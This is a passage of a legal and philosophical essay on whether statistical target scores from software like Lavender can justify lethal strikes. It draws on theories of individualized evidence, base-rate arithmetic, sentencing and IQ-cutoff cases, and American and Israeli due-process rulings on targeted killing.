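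Intelligence staff reportedly found that nine in ten of the names Lavender listed were correct. An army that attacks everyone on such a list for that reason treats them as the club would treat its spectators. The people on the list are worse off in one respect. Detectives start with an injured guard and look for whoever hurt him. As Schauer points out, real legal systems don't start with a defendant and then try to work out whether he did something, but software that rates a whole population starts with the person. Anton wasn't identified by investigating a particular rocket launch, so there are no traces of one that could clear him.

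### Thomson on cabs and luck

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain what is missing in such cases. In her main example, a cab weaves toward Mrs. Smith at night, and she swerves into a parked car and breaks both legs without seeing the cab's color. Red Cab runs six in ten of the cabs in town that night and Green Cab runs the rest, so the probability that Red Cab was responsible is 60%.

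*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) argues that evidence against a particular defendant must have a suitable causal connection with what the defendant supposedly did. In its example, a cab causes an accident, and the question is whether the cab belonged to Red Cab. If a witness says that the cab looked red, the cab's color would explain why it looked red. If Red Cab gave its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on and its driver seemed drunk, the two accidents would probably share a cause. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such causal connection with the accident.

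Numbers can pass this test. Suppose a company's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so Thomson counts the statistics as individualized evidence for him. (Warren McCleskey's lawyers relied on statistics about sentencing, and the Supreme Court would not draw this kind of conclusion from them.)

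A target score of 83 can combine individualized evidence with evidence that is not individualized. Suppose a fighter changes phones every few months to avoid surveillance. His being a fighter would then explain the changes, so they are individualized evidence that he is one. That evidence may still be very weak, because a great many civilians in wartime Gaza also change phones. Thomson similarly notes that the more private cars on the road are disguised as cabs, the weaker the evidence that something that looked like a cab was one. If the software also raises a man's score because he grew up in a district with many fighters, that part of the score is not individualized evidence, and neither is Red Cab's share of the cabs.

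Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, objects that this kind of software finds correlations but can't establish causes. On Thomson's account, this objection isn't decisive, because an analyst could supply the causal explanation as long as she can see which features raised the score.

Thomson admits that it is hard to say why a causal connection should matter, since it needn't make the conclusion any more probable. She begins her answer with a lottery in which Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets. Alfred can be 95% confident that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it, and he would be wrong to tell Bert to throw the tickets away. She then imagines that Tice and Simonson independently shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills Summers. Jurors who convict Tice of murder have an excellent reason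 to think him guilty, but it is just luck for them if their verdict is true. Thomson thinks that for a verdict to be just, the jurors need facts that guarantee its truth, provided they have understood those facts correctly.

How hard someone must look for a guarantee depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Thomson would tell a friend that there is cold chicken in the icebox if she had put some there that morning. But if a mistake would be terrible for the friend, she would get up and check first. The officers who went ahead because "statistically it's fine" made no such check.

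Thomson's argument is about courts, however. A jury declares that a man committed a crime, and that declaration affects him even before he is punished. A commander who attacks Anton makes no such declaration, and may have to act before the rockets arrive, with whatever information is available. Thomson's account explains why the officer should look for evidence that connects Anton to the rockets, but it doesn't show that an army must never act without such evidence.

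### Is all evidence statistical?

Other writers reply that every piece of evidence depends on generalizations. We believe the witness in the prison yard because witnesses like her are usually right. We treat a film of Anton loading rockets as proof because objects of that shape are usually rockets. Laurence Tribe, the law professor who led the opposition to mathematical proof in trials, conceded in a footnote that all factual evidence is ultimately statistical. Krauss (2022) argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistical evidence can be enough to convict.

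Thomson can accept the point about generalizations. Our confidence that the cab looked red because it was red may well come from statistics about eyesight, but it is still confidence in an explanation of why this particular cab looked red.

Bolinger's reply is more useful for targeting because it doesn't require a sharp line between two kinds of evidence. In Bolinger's view, someone may stop investigating and treat a question as closed only if the probability is both high and resilient, meaning that further information is unlikely to change it much. The remaining doubt must also be too small to affect what the person should do.

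Group statistics often fail the test of resilience. Suppose we learn that Alex is a pacifist and that only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults. The figure of 95% is now nearly useless, because Alex belongs to two groups whose rates support opposite predictions. Even the same records can support opposite conclusions, depending on how they are grouped. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments, women were admitted at a higher rate, but more of them had applied to the most selective departments.

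A target score can be just as fragile. An analyst might find that the known militant in a man's WhatsApp group is his brother-in-law, or that the group organizes football matches. If ten minutes of reading could overturn the score, the officer has a reason to do that reading before anyone fires, even if the score is usually right.

Bolinger also considers who suffers from the mistakes. When a court counts membership in a group as evidence of guilt, innocent members face a higher risk of conviction than other innocent people, and even those who are never charged may change how they live to avoid suspicion. Their complaint is strongest if they can't leave the group or shouldn't have to, as with race or religion. It is weaker if they can avoid membership, and one of Bolinger's examples of an avoidable feature is wearing a uniform.

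This gives an army a reason to identify targets by uniform rather than by score, even if both were equally accurate. A civilian can nearly always avoid dressing as a soldier, but a man in Gaza can't choose his relatives, and moving his family away from the bombing may raise his score.

### What it means to treat someone as an individual

Bolinger, now publishing as Renée Jorgensen, later examined software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Jorgensen (2021) explains in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that a risk score measures how often an outcome occurred among people in a database who resemble the offender, and gives no insight into his "true nature".

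Software that uses hundreds of variables can tailor a score very closely to each person, so it is hard to object that such a score isn't personal enough. Jorgensen instead understands the right to individual treatment as a right to a fair share of the burdens of law enforcement. On this view, officials may use only predictors that people can find out about and deliberately avoid.

No army could accept that condition, because fighters would read the list of predictors too. Jorgensen's theory also concerns people who live under a common system of law, which enemies in a war don't. But the theory does show what civilians lose when the predictors are secret. The law of armed conflict protects them if they stay out of the fighting, but a man who does so may still not know how to avoid being targeted.

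The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a less demanding standard in *We Are All Different* (2011), where he argues that treating people as individuals means considering all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. On this view, an officer may use the score but must also consider the rest of the file. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, likewise thinks that decision-makers may generalize as long as they respect the person's individuality. For Eidelson, this includes giving reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has chosen to live.

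On both accounts, it is wrong for an officer to spend 20 seconds checking a target's sex when she could have opened an intelligence file. An army that watches almost everybody must also do more, because it has more information available. But if the officer opens Anton's file and finds nothing relevant except the score, then on Lippert-Rasmussen's account she can rely on the score alone and still treat him as an individual. That may be the right use of the phrase, but it doesn't protect Anton if the score is often wrong, so someone still has to decide how strong the available evidence must be.

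### Two thresholds for 500,000 men

Much depends on where commanders set the threshold, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 500,000 men live in a territory and 30,000 of them are fighters. Software scores all 500,000, and the commanders can choose between two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fighters flagged | 80% | 95% |
| Share of civilians flagged | 1% | 5% |
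| Fighters on the list | 24,000 | 28,500 |
| Civilians on the list | 4,700 | 23,500 |
| Share of the list who are fighters | 84% | 55% |

The strict threshold correctly clears 99% of civilians, but a man on the list is 84% likely to be a fighter, not 99%. Fighters are 6% of the whole population, a share statisticians call the base rate. Civilians therefore outnumber them by almost 16 to one, so the 1% of civilians who are wrongly listed make up 16% of the list.

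Slightly more than half of the men flagged at the loose threshold are fighters, but the proportion is much lower among those added by lowering the threshold. The change adds 4,500 fighters and 18,800 civilians, so about four in five of the added men are civilians. If superiors lower the threshold because a unit has run out of targets, as the officer B. described, the unit's new targets come from this group.

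The same software also becomes less reliable when there are fewer fighters to find. With 5,000 fighters among the 500,000 men, the strict threshold would flag 4,000 of them and 4,950 civilians, so more than half the people on the list would be civilians. There could be fewer fighters because some have died or fled, or because an army has moved the software to a quieter district. A successful test early in a war is therefore weak evidence that the list will be accurate six months later.

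Even a system with a very low error rate can be wrong about a large share of the people it flags. Andersin imagines using facial recognition on 200,000 people with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would wrongly match about 200 of them (the article mistakenly says 2,000). If only 200 people in the crowd were fighters, at least half of the matches would be wrong.

A second source of evidence can make the list much more accurate. Suppose officers check everyone on the loose list for separate evidence, such as an intercepted order, and find it for 60% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians. If they keep only those names, the list shrinks to 17,100 fighters and 470 civilians, so 97% of the people on it are fighters. The army gives up the chance to attack 11,400 fighters and takes 23,030 civilians off the list. The improvement depends on the two sources being wrong about different people.

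Real commanders don't have a table like this one. To learn how often software flags civilians, testers need a sample of known civilians. Andersin quotes a 2021 assessment of that year's fighting in Gaza, which found that the Israeli military lacked data to teach its algorithms "what is not a target". An army in that position can count how many known fighters its software flags, but it can only guess how often the software flags civilians.

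### IQ scores near the cut-off

American courts have dealt with a similar problem when deciding which defendants are exempt from execution because of intellectual disability. Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before it would consider any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall had seven valid scores, all between 71 and 80, so the state refused to consider other evidence.

In *Hall v. Florida*, the Supreme Court majority wrote that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number". The Court rejected Florida's rule because it treated an IQ score as conclusive when experts would have considered other evidence, and because it ignored the score's margin of error. When the examiner in another case reported a score of 72, the margin of error ran from 69 to 75.

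An IQ score is much better evidence about a person than a target score is. The defendant answered the questions himself, and his ability helps to explain his answers, so the result passes Thomson's test. Psychologists also know roughly how large the error is. If an IQ score near the cut-off can't settle a defendant's case, Anton's score of 83 against a threshold of 80 should not settle his. *Hall* still allows states to use a cut-off for scores clearly outside the range of error. An army could claim the same freedom for very high target scores, but only after measuring their errors, which is difficult without a sample of known civilians.

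The score of 72 belonged to Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama court sentenced to death for the 1997 murder of Durk Van Dam. Smith scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. A federal judge called it a close case, considered his school records and difficulties in daily life as well as the scores, and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama argued that courts must consider the cumulative effect of the scores, for example by taking their average or median.

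In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the United States Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts may weigh several scores, but on May 21 it dismissed the case without deciding it, on the grounds that it should not have accepted the appeal. According to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, this left the ruling in Smith's favor in place. Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority. Sonia Sotomayor explained that nobody in the lower courts had argued for any particular way of combining scores. Samuel Alito, dissenting, complained that judges still had no guidance. Clarence Thomas wanted to overrule *Atkins* and abolish the exemption.

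Alabama reasonably argued that five scores in the 70s are stronger evidence than one, because random errors tend to cancel out. But the majority in *Hall* had noted that a flawed test, or one that examiners keep giving badly, can produce the same wrong result repeatedly. An officer faces the same problem when three programs that read the same phone records agree about Anton.

Sotomayor also quoted disability specialists who argued that when someone's scores cluster far below the average of 100, the true score is probably even lower. They attributed this to regression to the mean, which usually implies a true score closer to the average. More people have a true IQ a little above 72 than a little below it, so a person who scores 72 is more likely to have scored below their true IQ than above it. This is a milder version of the base-rate effect that put so many civilians on the invented list.

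### Eric Loomis's risk score

The best-known American ruling on algorithmic scores in sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him at high risk of committing further crimes, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

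Loomis objected that the company kept its method secret and that, because the score described groups, the judge had not sentenced him as an individual. The state's highest court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The sentence must rest on other reasons, and Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score. Reports that include a COMPAS score must also warn judges that it identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

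Under a rule like this, an officer could see Anton's score but could approve a strike only if the other evidence was sufficient by itself. The rule would be hard to enforce because the score could affect how the officer interprets that evidence. A judge who has just read "high risk" may find an ordinary criminal record more alarming, and an officer who has just read "83" may see an ordinary phone call as a signal. An armed force could reduce this effect by showing officers the score only after they had reviewed the other evidence and recorded an opinion.

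Some jurors count mitigating facts against the defendant, and risk scores can have the same effect. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (Dancy, 2026) lists parental neglect and experience of domestic violence among the factors that can raise an offender's risk score.

Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that fixing the bias in such tools would not be enough, because punishing people for what an algorithm predicts violates the principle that nobody should be punished more than they deserve. That objection is strong in sentencing but doesn't apply to an attack, because an attack is not a punishment.

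Another difference makes relying on a target score harder to excuse. COMPAS forecasts what a person may do, which nobody can check on the day of the sentence. Whether Anton belongs to an armed group is a fact about the present, so an army can investigate it, even if the answer may be hard to find.

### How sure an attacker must be

Under Article 50 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Andersin argues that Article 57's duty to verify targets also requires officers who use software like Lavender to take enough time over its recommendations, but acknowledges that nobody has established how much time is enough.

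Article 50 doesn't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption that a person is a civilian. Some doubt nearly always remains in war, so a strict reading could forbid almost every attack on people without uniforms. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the presumption doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his troops. In the *Galić* case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, from the information available, that the target was a combatant.

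The United States has never joined the Protocol. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, partly because a presumption might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A 2023 revision moved much closer to Article 50 by telling commanders to presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are lawful targets. It did not set a level of certainty, so an officer could still argue that a high score indicates that someone is a lawful target.

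Israel hasn't joined the Protocol either, but the 2006 Supreme Court ruling that required its soldiers to arrest suspects where possible also placed a heavy burden of proof on the army. In cases of doubt, the army had to verify carefully before attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities.

None of these standards comes with a number, but a simple calculation shows what a number would imply. Thomson compares the loss from wrongly relying on a claim with the loss from wrongly failing to rely on it. (American courts make a related comparison when they decide how much procedure to require.) Suppose that killing a civilian by mistake is *k* times as bad as sparing a fighter, and that *p* is the probability that the man is a fighter. An attack then reduces the expected harm only if

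*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the attacker must be more than 50% sure. If killing the civilian is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the attacker must be 90% sure, and if it is 19 times as bad, 95% sure.

In the invented example, 84% of the men on the strict list are fighters. A commander who attacks them all, with no further evidence, is acting as though killing a civilian were at most about five times as bad as sparing a fighter. Lowering the threshold is much harder to defend, because only 19% of the men this adds are fighters. Attacking them makes sense only if sparing a fighter is more than four times as bad as killing a civilian, which is very hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status.

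The calculation leaves out civilians who live with the target, and it treats all fighters as equally dangerous. A commander may reasonably accept more doubt about someone who seems about to launch a rocket than about a man asleep at home, whom the army could watch for another week. But differences in danger can justify the list only if the score measures danger, and Lavender reportedly rated how likely a man was to be a member of an armed group.

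Governments sometimes promise more certainty than the law requires. American rules once required "near certainty" for strikes in Somalia, a standard that came from President Barack Obama's 2013 policy for strikes outside active war zones. The first Trump administration lowered the requirement for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty", and the Biden administration restored the higher standard in 2022. Because these were policies, each president could change them without breaking any law.

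Such phrases are very open to interpretation. Even "beyond a reasonable doubt", which courts have used for centuries, means different things to different judges. In a survey that Thomson cites, almost a third of the judges translated it as a probability of 100%, while more than two-thirds chose 95% or less.

It also matters whether the officer must be certain who a man is or certain that he is a fighter. A drone crew that has followed a car all morning may be nearly certain that the driver is the man on the list. But if 84% of the people on the list are fighters, and the crew knows nothing else about him, the chance that he is a fighter is still no higher than 84%.

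## Due process before a targeted killing

In a targeted killing, officials choose one person in advance, often someone in a country where their own troops aren't fighting, and wait for an opportunity to kill him. This is about as close as war gets to a death sentence, and when the planning takes weeks, the government has time to check whether he belongs on its list. American lawyers have therefore asked whether the constitutional duty of due process applies, and how a government could satisfy it without warning the target. They mostly ask whether the government has the right person.

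In *Targeted Warfare* (2013), the law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes explain that the issue became pressing after 2001 because al-Qaeda's members wore no uniform. The United States therefore had to justify detaining or killing each person by what he had done or what role he played. Issacharoff and Pildes argue that once force depends on facts about one person, officials need something like a court's procedures to establish those facts.

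This describes the hunt for a famous terrorist well. It only partly describes targeting with software like Lavender, where the army gets each target's name but may attack him because he resembles other people.

### What a second reviewer is worth

American courts usually decide how much procedure the government owes someone by applying a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits until officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He could object in writing but could not have a hearing until the payments had stopped, and a decision then typically took more than a year.

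The justices weighed what Eldridge stood to lose against the government's interests, including the cost of more procedure. They also considered how likely the existing procedure was to err and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. Eldridge lost, partly because the government would repay him in full if he turned out to be right. Welfare recipients had won the right to a hearing before their payments stopped in 1970, because losing the money might leave them with nothing to live on while they waited. By that reasoning, someone the government plans to kill has the strongest claim to a safeguard beforehand. Pearlstein finds it hard to imagine a theory of due process that requires a hearing before the government stops a person's benefits but not before it kills him.

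An invented example shows how the test might work for a target list. Suppose a force proposes to kill 200 named people in a year, and 20 of them are not lawful targets. A second, independent reviewer spends two days on each file and catches half of these mistakes. The review takes 400 working days and spares ten people, or 40 days for each person spared. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly blocks strikes on nine of the 180 lawful targets. Analysts can come back with better evidence, but some of the nine may kill someone in the meantime. Even so, saving a life justifies 40 days of an officer's time, and the review would do more harm than good only if the delays led to several deaths.

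If only two of the 200 names were wrong, the same reviewer would work 400 days to save one person and would still delay about ten justified strikes. The safeguard's value thus depends on an error rate that armies seldom know. It also depends on the reviewer's independence, because a reviewer who reads the first analyst's conclusion and looks for confirmation may not catch any errors.

### Hamdi's hearing and Thomas's missile

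Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2004) applied the *Mathews* test to wartime detention in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*. The government said that Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, had fought for the Taliban in Afghanistan. It held him in a navy brig, relying on a written statement by a Pentagon official. Writing for four justices, O'Connor held that Hamdi was entitled to learn the factual basis for calling him an enemy combatant and to have a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker.

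O'Connor required much less than a trial. The government could use hearsay, the decision-maker could presume that the government's evidence was right unless Hamdi rebutted it, and a military tribunal might be enough. She wanted an "errant tourist, embedded journalist, or local aid worker" to be able to prove that the military had made a mistake. An interrogation did not count as a hearing, because the interrogator was not neutral. Hamdi never got his hearing. A few months later, the government sent him to Saudi Arabia on the condition that he give up his U.S. citizenship.

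None of this process was due until the military had captured someone and decided to keep him. Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that if the government must give notice and a hearing before it takes a person's liberty in wartime, then by the same logic it would have to notify people before it bombs them. He cited a CIA drone strike in Yemen in November 2002 that had killed an American citizen along with an al-Qaeda leader and four others. He knew that his colleagues would not require a hearing in such a case, and he thought they should not require one for Hamdi either. In his view, due process required only that the executive decide in good faith.

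Thomas is clearly right about a firefight. But the *Mathews* test can require more procedure for some military operations than for others, because the burden of added procedure varies. It is enormous for a soldier under fire and small for officials who have had a name on a list for a year. Thomas also doubted that judges have the information or expertise to second-guess the military. That is a serious reason to keep courts away from target lists, but not a reason for the executive to skip careful checks of its own.

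### The legal case for killing al-Awlaki

Anwar al-Awlaki was born in the United States and became known for sermons that called for attacks on Americans. Officials said he had joined al-Qaeda in Yemen and helped organize the attempted bombing of an airliner over Detroit in 2009. In July 2010, Justice Department lawyers concluded in a secret memorandum that the military or the CIA could lawfully kill him.

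They accepted that the Constitution probably protected al-Awlaki to some extent even in Yemen, and they used the *Mathews* test as O'Connor had. But they thought the government owed him no further process as long as top intelligence officials had reviewed the evidence that he was a continued and imminent threat, capture was infeasible, and the agencies kept checking whether it had become feasible. The military also promised to accept his surrender if he offered it.

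His father sued in 2010 to prevent the killing. A judge ruled that the father could not bring the claim on his son's behalf and that courts could not decide such a question. The drone strike followed in September 2011. The Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), a draft white paper dated that November, gives a more general version of the argument. It covers a senior al-Qaeda leader whom an "informed, high-level official" has found to be an imminent threat. On the lawyers' reading, a threat can be imminent without clear evidence of a particular attack in the near future, and a leader who is continually planning attacks always qualifies.

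The capture condition is valuable because it offers an enemy fighter more than most lawyers think the law of armed conflict does. The lawyers agreed that wrongly killing a citizen is even worse than wrongly detaining one, but their analysis is weak because they did not ask who would check the official's finding. D'Errico's *Executive Power, Drone Executions, and the Due Process Rights of American Citizens* makes a similar criticism of the 2010 memorandum, which considered no extra process except capture.

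The ACLU objected that the white paper assumes the target is a senior al-Qaeda leader. It compared this to assuming that a defendant is guilty and then asking whether a trial would be useful. The comparison seems fair, because the *Mathews* test is largely about how often officials are wrong, and nobody can apply it properly while assuming that they are right.

Al-Awlaki is a poor example of mistaken identity because there was a great deal of public evidence against him. But the strike also killed Samir Khan, another American, and two weeks later a different strike killed al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son. The government said it had not targeted either of them. Relatives sued over the three deaths. In 2014, Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that al-Awlaki's death raised a "plausible" due process claim, as D'Errico notes, but she dismissed the case because she found that the relatives could not sue officials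 for damages over such a strike.

### An officer who argues against the strike

Pearlstein compares targeted killing with the death penalty, starting from how much procedure Americans demand when the government seeks a death sentence in court. By her count, half of the Bill of Rights limits how the government may obtain one. The target of a planned strike gets no notice, and no one has a chance to be heard on his behalf, before or after.

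Pearlstein argues that the government wants accuracy almost as much as the target does. A strike on the wrong person wastes a weapon and may turn people against the United States. An Army manual she cites warns that killing five insurgents is counterproductive if the civilian harm leads fifty others to join. Misidentifications are the most promising mistakes to try to reduce. In one set of interviews she cites, they accounted for 70% of the incidents in which American strikes harmed civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan, weapon failures for 22%, and deliberate decisions to accept the harm for 8%. The number of interviews was small, so these figures are rough.

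Pearlstein's main proposal is an opposition advocate, a military professional who would examine the evidence independently and make the best case against each planned strike. The advocate would join the process early, while staff are still checking the intelligence and the law. She points out that the CIA used a "red team" to challenge its own evidence before the bin Laden raid. An advocate could be especially useful where several layers of review all rely on the first, so that a tentative suggestion starts to look like settled fact.

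This advocate is the closest equivalent to a defense lawyer in any of these proposals, but he would do only half of a capital lawyer's job. He would argue that Anton, the driver from the depot, is not a fighter, but would have no reason to argue that a fighter deserves to live. He would also have only the file to work from, whereas a defense lawyer could ask Anton why he keeps changing phones and send an investigator to talk to his brother. He might hesitate to annoy the commander who decides his next promotion, so an army would need to put him outside that commander's chain of command.

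Pearlstein also suggests that the government could publicly name every group with which it considers itself at war, which would give notice without warning anyone of a particular strike. In 2013, however, a senior Pentagon official could not tell a Senate committee whether a formal list of al-Qaeda's allies existed. Courts had been stricter about notice when money was at stake. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the State Department should normally warn certain groups before designating them as terrorist organizations, so that they could argue against the designation.

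An advocate can't help when the file is correct but the drone follows the wrong car. For such late mistakes, and for urgent strikes, Pearlstein would require a neutral, independent arbiter to hold a formal hearing afterwards.

### Investigations after the strike

In *Due Process and Targeted Killing of Terrorists*, Murphy and Radsan (2010), the latter a former CIA lawyer, rely mainly on review after the strike. They answer Thomas that the Supreme Court gave detainees a hearing only after their detention had begun. The equivalent for a missile strike would be a lawsuit after the attack, which would not require anyone to warn a terrorist. They admit that such suits would be extremely rare, not least because the person with the best claim would usually be dead.

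Murphy and Radsan therefore want the executive to police itself. Independent officials would investigate every targeted killing by the CIA and publish as much as national security allows. Murphy and Radsan think the Constitution requires this no matter who the target is or where he lives. They rely on *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), which let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention in American courts.

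That step has become harder to defend. The United States fully controlled Guantánamo but does not control rural Yemen, and in 2020 the Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside American territory generally have no rights under the Constitution. Nearly everyone on an American target list is a foreigner abroad, so for them independent investigation is probably best defended as good policy or as a requirement of international law.

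In its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, Israel's Supreme Court used international law to reach a similar requirement. The army had argued that militants were unlawful combatants, a third category between soldiers and civilians. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, treated them as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. He read that phrase broadly enough to cover someone who drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it, but not someone who sells militants food or medicine. It would cover Anton if he really carried rockets to launch sites.

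Barak held that each targeted killing had to be judged on its own facts, and he neither approved nor banned the policy as a whole. The army had to verify the target, arrest him instead where possible, hold a thorough and independent investigation after a killing and, in suitable cases, compensate innocent civilians it had harmed. This is a kind of individual treatment, but it concerns the person's conduct and whether soldiers could arrest him. It also leaves the army considerable discretion. The American lawyers who approved the killing of al-Awlaki cited the same judgment to support the point that arrest is sometimes impossible or too dangerous.

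One Israeli case shows what such an investigation can achieve. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on the house in Gaza where Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, was staying. The bomb killed him and more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. A commission appointed by the government in 2008 reported in 2011 that the harm had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence, and recommended no prosecutions. The commission identified what had gone wrong, but nine years is far too long to wait if the military is using the same intelligence methods to choose new targets every day.

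### Two journalists and a kill list

Murphy and Radsan thought a suitable plaintiff would have to be alive. Two journalists who believed that the United States was trying to kill them sued in 2017. One of them, Ahmad Zaidan, had been Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Leaked National Security Agency slides, which *The Intercept* published in 2015, described SKYNET, a program that searched phone records for the travel and calling habits of al-Qaeda couriers. The slides used Zaidan as an example and labeled him both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. Reporters who interview militants travel to meet them and call the people around them, so their phone records can look much like a courier's.

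Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporting from rebel-held Syria, said five air attacks narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016. He alleged that data from his phone and other devices had drawn the attacks, according to Law Commentary's *Department of Justice Lawyer Argues the US Can Target/Kill American Citizens*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Zaidan v. Trump* summarizes why he and his co-plaintiff, Zaidan, believed they were on a "Kill List".

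Collyer was again the judge. In 2018 she dismissed Zaidan's claim as too speculative, because a person could be in an intelligence database without being on a list of people to kill. She let Kareem continue because five near misses in three months gave him some grounds for his belief. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* explains both rulings. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), Collyer suggested that no constitutional right may be more essential than due process before the government takes a life, but she dismissed the case.

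Kareem appealed. One of the appeal judges, Patricia Millett, told the government's lawyer that his position was extraordinary because it would let the government decide to kill American citizens with no court able to review the decision. The court never settled that issue, because Judge Karen Henderson (2021) ruled that Kareem had no standing, meaning that he had not shown enough of a personal injury to bring the case. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Kareem v. Haspel*, he had not plausibly alleged that the United States carried out any of the five bombings and aimed it at him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021 (Reprieve, *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*, 2021).

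Henderson's ruling is not unreasonable on the facts. Syrian and Russian aircraft were bombing the same region that summer, and a war reporter can expect explosions nearby. Nobody has established that Kareem was on a list. But his case shows how little a lawsuit can do for a living target. Zaidan had a document showing that software had picked him out, though no missile had come near him. Kareem had no such document to support his account of the near misses. Before a court would consider whether he was on a secret list, he needed evidence that only the government could have given him.

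Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, anticipated much of this difficulty in *Predicting Enemies* (2018). She calls the problem a "double black box", in which armed forces use hard-to-understand algorithms in operations that outsiders can't see. She expected the military to adopt software like that already used by police and judges to predict which people and places were dangerous. She thinks it should learn from the disputes over that software's biased data, unreliable predictions and secret methods before it faces the same ones. She also wants the military to state publicly which laws and policies govern its algorithms.

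Criminal justice is a useful model for testing software, but many of its lessons come from people who can challenge the results. Eric Loomis lost his challenge to the COMPAS score, but because he brought it, judges in Wisconsin must now read a warning about such scores. Loomis knew that his score existed and had a lawyer, whereas Zaidan learned of his only from a leak. An armed force that wants the same lessons therefore has to appoint someone to make complaints on behalf of its targets, who cannot make them themselves.

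### Are drug smugglers combatants?

Every safeguard so far tests whether a person fits the category of people the government may kill. The dispute over the American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific is about the category itself rather than software. The first strike, on September 2, 2025, killed 11 people on a boat that President Trump said belonged to a Venezuelan gang. By the end of the year, the strikes had killed more than 100 people. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. Its supporters argue that the drugs kill so many Americans that smuggling them amounts to an attack.

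Most experts on the law of war who have commented reject the claim that the United States is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, and I think they are right. Fighting between a state and an armed group normally becomes an armed conflict only when it involves "protracted armed violence", a phrase the Department of Justice quoted in its 2011 white paper. Selling illegal drugs is a crime, but it is not armed violence. When it targeted al-Qaeda, the government could also cite the September 11 attacks and Congress's authorization of force. It had no equivalent for the cartels when the strikes began. Without an armed conflict, the smugglers are criminal suspects, and officers may kill them only to stop an immediate threat to life. A court that convicted them would normally send them to prison.

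The strikes would also have trouble meeting the conditions that the department's lawyers set for al-Awlaki. The lawyers required that capture be infeasible, but the Coast Guard has stopped and boarded suspected drug boats for decades. After a Pentagon briefing in October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs said officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to identify the individuals on a boat before attacking it, only to connect the boat to a designated group.

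The treatment of survivors shows the difference between killing and custody. Two men survived the first strike on September 2 and were clinging to the wreckage when a second strike killed them. Even in a real armed conflict, shipwrecked people are *hors de combat* unless they go on fighting, and the Pentagon's manual gives firing on them as an example of a clearly illegal order. In October the Navy rescued two survivors of another strike. The United States had tried to kill both men based on information it never put before a court, and then sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador without charging them. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there.

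An opposition advocate could argue that a particular boat carried fishermen, but he would be much less useful if his instructions defined every smuggler as a combatant. Similarly, a defense lawyer in Zambia could do little for an armed robber once the statute made the death sentence mandatory.

### Checking 37,000 names

A list as long as Lavender's has the opposite problem. Treating an actual Hamas fighter as a target doesn't stretch the law, but the list has far more names than anyone can argue about. If one name in ten were wrong, the reviewer from the earlier example would face the following work.

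| | 200 names | 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly listed | 20 | 3,700 |
| Mistakes the review catches | 10 | 1,850 |
| Working days needed | 400 | 74,000 |
| Reviewers needed to finish in 20 working days | 20 | 3,700 |

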